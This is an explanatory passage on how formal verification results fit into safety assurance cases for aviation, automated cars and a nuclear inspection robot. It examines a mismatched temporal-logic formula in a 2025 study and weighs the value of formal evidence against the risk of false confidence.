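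DO-178C is the main guidance for aviation software, and its 2011 supplement DO-333 describes how developers can use formal methods to meet some of its verification objectives. Those objectives rely on tracing code back to written requirements, which doesn't work well for a trained network. In its guidance on machine learning, the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, therefore asks for "learning assurance", meaning evidence about the data and the training process as well as the finished network. The EU AI Act largely leaves cars and aircraft to their own sector rules instead of applying its high-risk requirements to them directly.

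### How a result enters an assurance case

Engineers often draw an assurance case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The diagram starts with a goal at the top, such as "the car keeps a legal distance on dry motorways". A strategy splits this goal into smaller goals, and each needs a piece of evidence, called a solution. A context box records what a goal refers to, such as a formula or a set of driving conditions.

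In this example, the model checker's result is the solution for only one of the smaller goals, that the model satisfies the formula. The lawyers' review supports the goal that the formula captures the rule, and replayed traces support the goal that the car matches the model. A diagram that led straight from the top goal to the model checker's result would omit these other two goals, which somebody still has to justify.

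Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, automate part of this work for a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store. The robot visits four points in a fixed order. It switches to "caution" mode and slows down if the radiation passes a first threshold, and it stops and waits for recovery if the radiation passes a second. One model checker checks the robot's logic, for example whether the robot can get stuck or accept an operator's command in a dangerous mode. Another, PRISM, calculates the probability of events such as the robot entering a forbidden zone.

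Whenever an engineer saves a changed list of properties, a program reruns PRISM and rebuilds the assurance argument. The top goal is that the robot satisfies the listed properties, and each property has a smaller goal that links to its formula as context and to PRISM's result as solution. Without such a program, people update assurance cases mostly by hand, which is expensive and leads to mistakes. Engineers still have to link the results about the robot's logic by hand and add the notes that would connect the argument to runtime monitors, which are themselves future work.

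The study lists 17 properties for PRISM, which calculates a number for 11 of them. If PRISM calculated a 2% chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone, that result would not support a safety claim until somebody decided what probability is acceptable.

At least one of the other six has a formula that doesn't match its description. In words, it guarantees that warning-level radiation always makes the robot switch to caution mode. The formula requires only that, with probability 1,

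◇(*warning* ∧ *caution*),

meaning that at some point there is a warning while the robot is in caution mode. A robot that reacts to the first warning and ignores the second satisfies this. A perfectly good robot fails it if some missions never meet warning-level radiation. The description calls for something closer to □(*warning* ⇒ ◇*caution*). Language models make similar mistakes when they translate rules into logic, and here the program would copy the faulty formula into the assurance case along with PRISM's verdict.

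Abeywickrama and colleagues also compare their approach with principles for AI that the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published jointly. They describe the robot's emergency mode there as immediate withdrawal, but in both models the robot halts where it is, which could be in the middle of a radiation hot spot. An assessor who read only the comparison would misunderstand what the proofs cover.

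### The case for formal evidence, and the risk of false confidence

The fuel error is a good reason to ask manufacturers for formal evidence, because it would have mattered only on a flight with little fuel left, and nobody had simulated one. Formal evidence is also easy to keep current, since an engineer can repeat the check after each software update.

Writing a rule as a formula also makes its interpretation visible. An assessor can read that the automated car has three seconds to restore its distance after a cut-in, and object that two would be safer. If a car has only passed road tests, the same choice may be hidden in its code or in a network's training data.

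Critics can reply that a proof makes people trust the whole argument more than they should. "Verified" sounds conclusive, and few assessors can read temporal logic, so most can't tell a correct formula from a faulty one when the tool returns "true" for both. The manufacturer also has a commercial interest in passing, and it chooses the formula, the braking values and the environment model. It could meet a distance rule in the model by assuming better brakes than the vehicle has.

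This danger doesn't justify rejecting formal evidence, because simulation has much the same weakness. A manufacturer also chooses its simulator's scenarios and how hard the simulated cars brake. With a formal model, an assessor can at least demand the complete list of assumptions and change one. For example, raising the assumed braking of the vehicle ahead would show how much the result depends on it.

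Assessors could also ask for checks that don't require them to read the formulas. A lawyer could confirm the plain-language version of each rule, and the manufacturer could show that its formula rejects a set of recorded violations that someone else chose. For the inspection robot, a trace in which it ignores a second warning would have exposed the faulty formula.

There is little evidence so far of how regulators would use such results. Webster and colleagues describe evidence that a regulator could receive, and Abeywickrama and colleagues judge for themselves how well their method fits the regulators' principles, but neither study reports a regulator's assessment. A trial would show whether a proof helps assessors find faults or makes them less careful. Assessors would review the same safety case with and without the proof, and some cases would include a deliberately wrong formula.
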